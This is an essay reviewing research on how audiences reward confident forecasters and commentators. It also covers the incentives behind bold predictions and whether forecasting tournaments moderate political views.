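Few readers see a scorecard like CXO's, so they judge commentators by other signs, and confidence is one of the easiest to notice. In experiments, people tend to prefer confident advisers when they can't easily check the record. Once they see that a confident speaker was wrong, they usually trust that speaker less than a cautious one who made the same mistake. But speakers who conveyed confidence only through their manner often avoid this loss of trust. Listeners also accept uncertainty more readily when a speaker states it as a number than when the speaker hesitates.

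### Preferring the overconfident adviser

In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave probabilities that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. They thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment the extra confidence also affected how many correct judgments they thought the adviser had made.

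Price and Stone call this a confidence heuristic, meaning that people use confidence as a shortcut for judging knowledge. A made-up example shows why the shortcut is hard to resist. Two advisers estimate the chance that each of ten stocks will rise. One says 70% for every stock, the other says 90%, and seven rise. Both leaned the right way seven times, so a listener who counts hits will see no difference between them. The cautious adviser has the better Brier score (0.21 against 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better), but few listeners will work that out.

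Trusting a confident speaker is sometimes reasonable, because people who know more are often more confident, though the link can be weak. Confidence is a poor guide when speakers have a reason to sound surer than they are.

### When listeners learn that the speaker was wrong

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues found in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that mistakes can reverse the preference for confidence. Jarrett describes their two experiments in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007). In one, 48 students read a version of a trial transcript in which a key witness was either certain or unsure. Half the students also saw the witness make an error about when a thief had left the victim's room. The certain witness was more credible than the unsure one unless students had seen the error, which made the certain witness the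 less credible of the two.

In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible at first, but the unsure one more credible after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney's explanation is that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they get evidence of how well a person's confidence matches their accuracy.

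This seems to conflict with the results from the stock advisers. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that the results differed because of how easily people could check accuracy. One obvious mistake by a witness is easier to judge than a series of probabilities for different stocks. They tested this in two experiments. Participants guessed strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, with a chance of a prize for accuracy. After each guess, they saw an estimate from an adviser who they believed had seen a full-body photograph, and they could then revise their own.

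Confident advisers said they were about 95% sure of a ten-pound range, and unconfident ones about 30% sure. The researchers had some advisers get all five photographs right and others get all five wrong. The table shows how credible participants found the advisers when they received free feedback on accuracy. The first experiment had 184 participants, and 120 people received free feedback in the second.

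| Adviser | Credibility, first experiment (higher is better) | Credibility, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Accurate and unconfident | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Inaccurate and unconfident | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Inaccurate and confident | 2.23 | 2.39 |

Accuracy had the largest effect on how participants rated advisers, and inaccurate advisers got lower ratings if they had been confident. But in both experiments, participants with inaccurate advisers still moved their estimates a little over halfway towards the advice, and they didn't clearly discount it more when the adviser had been confident. Following the advice was partly sensible, because they thought the adviser had a better photograph. The result also suggests that a pundit with a bad reputation can still influence people.

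The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied whether people could check their adviser's accuracy. Some got feedback for free, some could buy it and some got none. The percentages below show how far people moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
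| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| Available at a price | 77% | 54% | Yes |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |

Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Among those who could buy feedback, 53% of people with an unconfident adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of people with a confident one. Feedback was expensive, at one lottery ticket when people could earn at most two per photograph. Checking a columnist's record also takes a lot of work, because it means reading years of old columns. People who never bought feedback moved 83% of the way towards confident advisers and 42% towards unconfident ones, while buyers followed both about equally. However, the buyers chose to check, so they may have been more sceptical from the start.

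An earlier experiment by Don Moore, one of the three researchers, was more like a market for punditry. In each of eight rounds, people guessing weights saw how confident four volunteers were, then chose one to buy advice from. Confidence influenced their choices more than past accuracy did, according to Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*.

### Looking confident without saying so

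People sometimes suffer no penalty when their overconfidence is exposed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues suggest that the penalty depends on whether people express their confidence in words or by their manner. They asked 444 people to choose between two partners for a game of judging emotions from faces. The pair's average score affected their chance of winning a $50 prize.

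In the written version, one candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority in a practice round, while the other expected to be below average. In the video version, both candidates talked about themselves without mentioning the practice round. One sprawled across the chairs and spoke firmly, while the other hunched and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. The researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people and an age-guessing task.

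| How the candidate showed confidence | Chose the confident candidate before seeing scores | After seeing scores |
|---|---|---|
| In writing, main experiment | 68% | 40% |
| By manner, main experiment | 69% | 67% |
| In writing, repeat | 59% | 36% |
| By manner, repeat | 69% | 66% |

Confidence expressed through manner has an advantage over confidence expressed in words, which the researchers call plausible deniability. Someone who speaks loudly hasn't committed to being 60% or 95% sure, so a bad score can't contradict them. The candidate who sprawled in his seat had made no claim about the practice round, so participants had little reason to call him a liar. In one of the later experiments, the researchers clearly tied a candidate's confident manner to a claim about performance, and it then hurt the candidate as much as words did.

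This may help explain why vague predictions work so well on television. A guest who says in a commanding voice that a crisis "could" follow gains credibility from the voice and can later point out that they only said "could". In Medical Xpress (2018), Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers, discusses a less careful prediction, Kenneth Adelman's claim that a war would be a "cakewalk". Nobody can prove a prediction wrong before the event, but "cakewalk" left Adelman almost no excuse once people had died. However, choosing a partner for a small game is very different from following a commentator for years, especially one whose politics the audience shares.

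### Probabilities are not the same as hesitation

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants to test whether audiences want certainty, as many commentators assume. In most of the studies, participants predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Before each prediction, they saw advice that the researchers had derived from well-calibrated betting markets.

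The wording made a large difference. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's summary of the studies, reports that participants marked advisers down for starting with "I am not sure but". They did not mark advisers down for giving a range, and they rated "There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game" more highly than a flat statement that the Cubs would win. However, they liked predictions with "probably" less than certain ones.

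When people had to choose between an adviser who said a team would win and one who gave an approximate percentage chance, more than 80% chose the uncertain adviser. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later tested numerical estimates. In all but one of those studies, people were at least somewhat more likely to adopt an adviser's estimate over their own when the adviser included a confidence interval, a range likely to contain the true value.

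These results are encouraging for honest forecasters, but they don't rule out the confidence heuristic. Gaertig and Simmons mostly compared a probability with a flat claim. In Price and Stone's study, both advisers gave probabilities, and students preferred the adviser whose probabilities were more extreme. The unconfident advisers in the weight-guessing experiments also stated their doubt as a number, and they were much less persuasive than confident advisers when there was no feedback. Gaertig and Simmons also found in one study that people liked uncertain advice more when the probability was high. A commentator who says 60% may therefore compete well against someone who says "it will happen" but still lose listeners to someone who says 90%.

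The sports studies also left out reputation, because each piece of advice came from a different person. Sports fans know that favourites sometimes lose, but people may be less tolerant of a range or a percentage on a subject where they think an expert should know the answer. Rude (2023) proposes that the kind of uncertainty people perceive could explain why some of the results conflict.

It isn't clear whether thoughtful audiences are less impressed by confidence. Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser, but *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowered their average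 confidence. Forecasters need to vary their confidence to discriminate well, so this response at least rewards a useful habit.

### What commentators gain from bold claims

If audiences rarely check predictions, a commentator can gain more from a bold one than from an accurate one. Harford (2018) observes in *Why good forecasters become better people* that people usually forget bad forecasts, while a forecaster can benefit from a spectacular success for years. Someone who makes ten unrelated predictions, each with a 10% chance of coming true, has a 65% chance of at least one success. Broadcasters' demand for confident guests adds to the temptation to make bold claims, and may explain the mild negative link between fame and accuracy among Tetlock's experts.

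Even if every prediction were checked, commentators could still have an incentive to misreport their evidence. Suppose most people think a government has a 90% chance of surviving, and a commentator has weak private evidence that it will fall. If she wants to look well informed, she may do better to predict survival, because that prediction will probably come true. *Looking into Crystal Balls* tested incentives of this kind in a laboratory, where evaluators compared reports with what happened. Participants reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and many told the truth even when lying would have served them better. Asking commentators for probabilities and grading them with a proper score would avoid the problem.

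Political loyalty gives commentators another reason to distort their predictions. Harford describes many public forecasts as bluff, attention-seeking or cheerleading, and his examples include the British minister David Davis's 2016 promise that Brexit would have "no downside". Such a promise can encourage supporters, while a careful list of risks might help the other side. Partisan audiences probably forgive a wrong prediction of victory more easily than a correct prediction of defeat, although none of the experiments above tested this.

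### Is it fair to score commentary?

Harford doubts that statements like Davis's were really forecasts, which suggests a serious defence of punditry. Much commentary is meant to persuade or explain. A columnist can show how a court reached its decision, or argue that a war is unjust, without predicting anything. Scoring her only on her few predictions would miss most of what readers get from her work.

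Some predictions are also attempts to change the future. If a writer's warning of famine brings in enough food to prevent it, she has achieved her purpose even though her prediction was wrong, so a low Brier score would be the wrong goal for her. Exploring possible futures can also be useful because, in Harford's experience of scenario planning, people may find it less confrontational to discuss the future than to argue about the present.

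Commentators who use a prediction to support an argument can't excuse a wrong prediction by saying that they were only trying to persuade. Tetlock and colleagues point out that policy debates often rest on competing predictions about what each policy would do. If a columnist supports an invasion because she says it will be short and cheap, readers need to know how likely that is, whatever else the column achieves.

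Writers can make the distinction clear in advance. Someone warning of famine could say what will happen if no aid arrives by June, and that prediction could be tested if none arrives. An advocate could say that she is making the case for one side, as a lawyer does. Such an explanation is much less convincing when it comes only after a prediction has failed, as it did when Dick Morris spoke of his "duty" to Mitt Romney's campaign.

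### Do forecasting tournaments moderate political views?

Tournaments might change the incentives by asking partisans for probabilities and keeping score. A 2019 study by Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and the psychologist Hal Arkes tested whether tournaments also moderate people's politics. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), gives the example of people who say Donald Trump will either start a ruinous trade war or save American factory workers. A tournament makes them consider outcomes in between.

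The researchers randomly assigned volunteers either to forecast US events or to make no forecasts. One question was whether Trump would announce within his first 100 days that the US was leaving the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. By the end, the forecasters reported more moderate political views than the other volunteers and attributed more moderate views to their opponents.

Harford suggests that forecasting exposes gaps in people's knowledge. In other research, people asked to explain how a policy such as the US Affordable Care Act works became humbler and more moderate. A forecaster who expects parliament to reject a deal likewise has to consider how it might pass.

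The random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison between forecasters and the general public. However, Good Judgment's summary describes the forecasters as people who "actively engaged" over two years. If the researchers left out those who lost interest, the remaining forecasters may have differed from the comparison group in ways unrelated to forecasting. Participants also reported their own attitudes, and people who have spent months giving careful probabilities may want to appear moderate. Moderate views aren't necessarily correct, and Harford acknowledges that centrism is not always a virtue.

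### Contests between opposing camps

Tetlock wants to go further and have rival camps compete in public. In the 2014 paper, he and his colleagues propose "reputational bets", in which each side says beforehand what it expects and agrees to adjust its confidence according to the result. One example is a dispute among psychologists over whether unconscious racial bias persists when employers hold managers accountable for fair treatment. Both camps would help design the studies and predict the size of the effects. A side that kept losing would find it harder to explain its failures away. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017) returned to the idea in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*.

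Tetlock and his colleagues mention the objection that tournaments are gimmicks that reward luck and humiliate the losers. They answer that tournaments should be designed well, which in practice means asking many questions, since even 100 may not show which of two similar forecasters is better. Persuading well-known people to enter is harder. Tetlock had to promise his original experts anonymity, and a famous columnist with a loyal audience could lose much from a public score and gain little.

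Choosing the questions is also difficult. Opponents in a debate about immigration or taxes may agree about next year's figures but disagree about effects over decades or about what is fair. Public interest won't necessarily produce the right questions either. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* argues that public prediction markets attract enough traders only when a story is already big, and that questions on health and climate have done poorly. An independent panel could choose less popular questions, but both sides would have to trust it.

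A University of Pennsylvania project (2022), which Tetlock and the psychologist Cory Clark advised, planned two three-year forecasting tournaments on human progress, one for specialists and superforecasters and one for the public, partly to make people more open-minded and less polarised. In *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) analysed the first year of the public tournament, in which 518 people forecast outcomes such as carbon dioxide levels, US poverty and armed conflicts.

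After making their own forecasts, participants read forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from five teammates. The researchers had adapted these from specialists' answers, and randomly assigned people to see either similar or diverse views. Diverse views did not make one-year forecasts more accurate or make people warmer towards political groups. Those who had read similar views rated conservatives more warmly.

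This doesn't contradict the earlier finding that forecasting moderates people's views, because everyone in Chen's study made forecasts. The exercise also took no more than 90 minutes, including the questionnaires, and the diverse views were different forecasts, not necessarily opposing political positions. But *Predicting progress*, a three-year study of 520 people forecasting similar trends, also found that seeing diverse predictions didn't improve accuracy. People who recognised the limits of their knowledge were more accurate and updated their forecasts more often. Putting opponents in the same tournament may therefore achieve little unless they are willing to change their minds. Neither study tested what happens when well-known commentators have to defend their scores in public.
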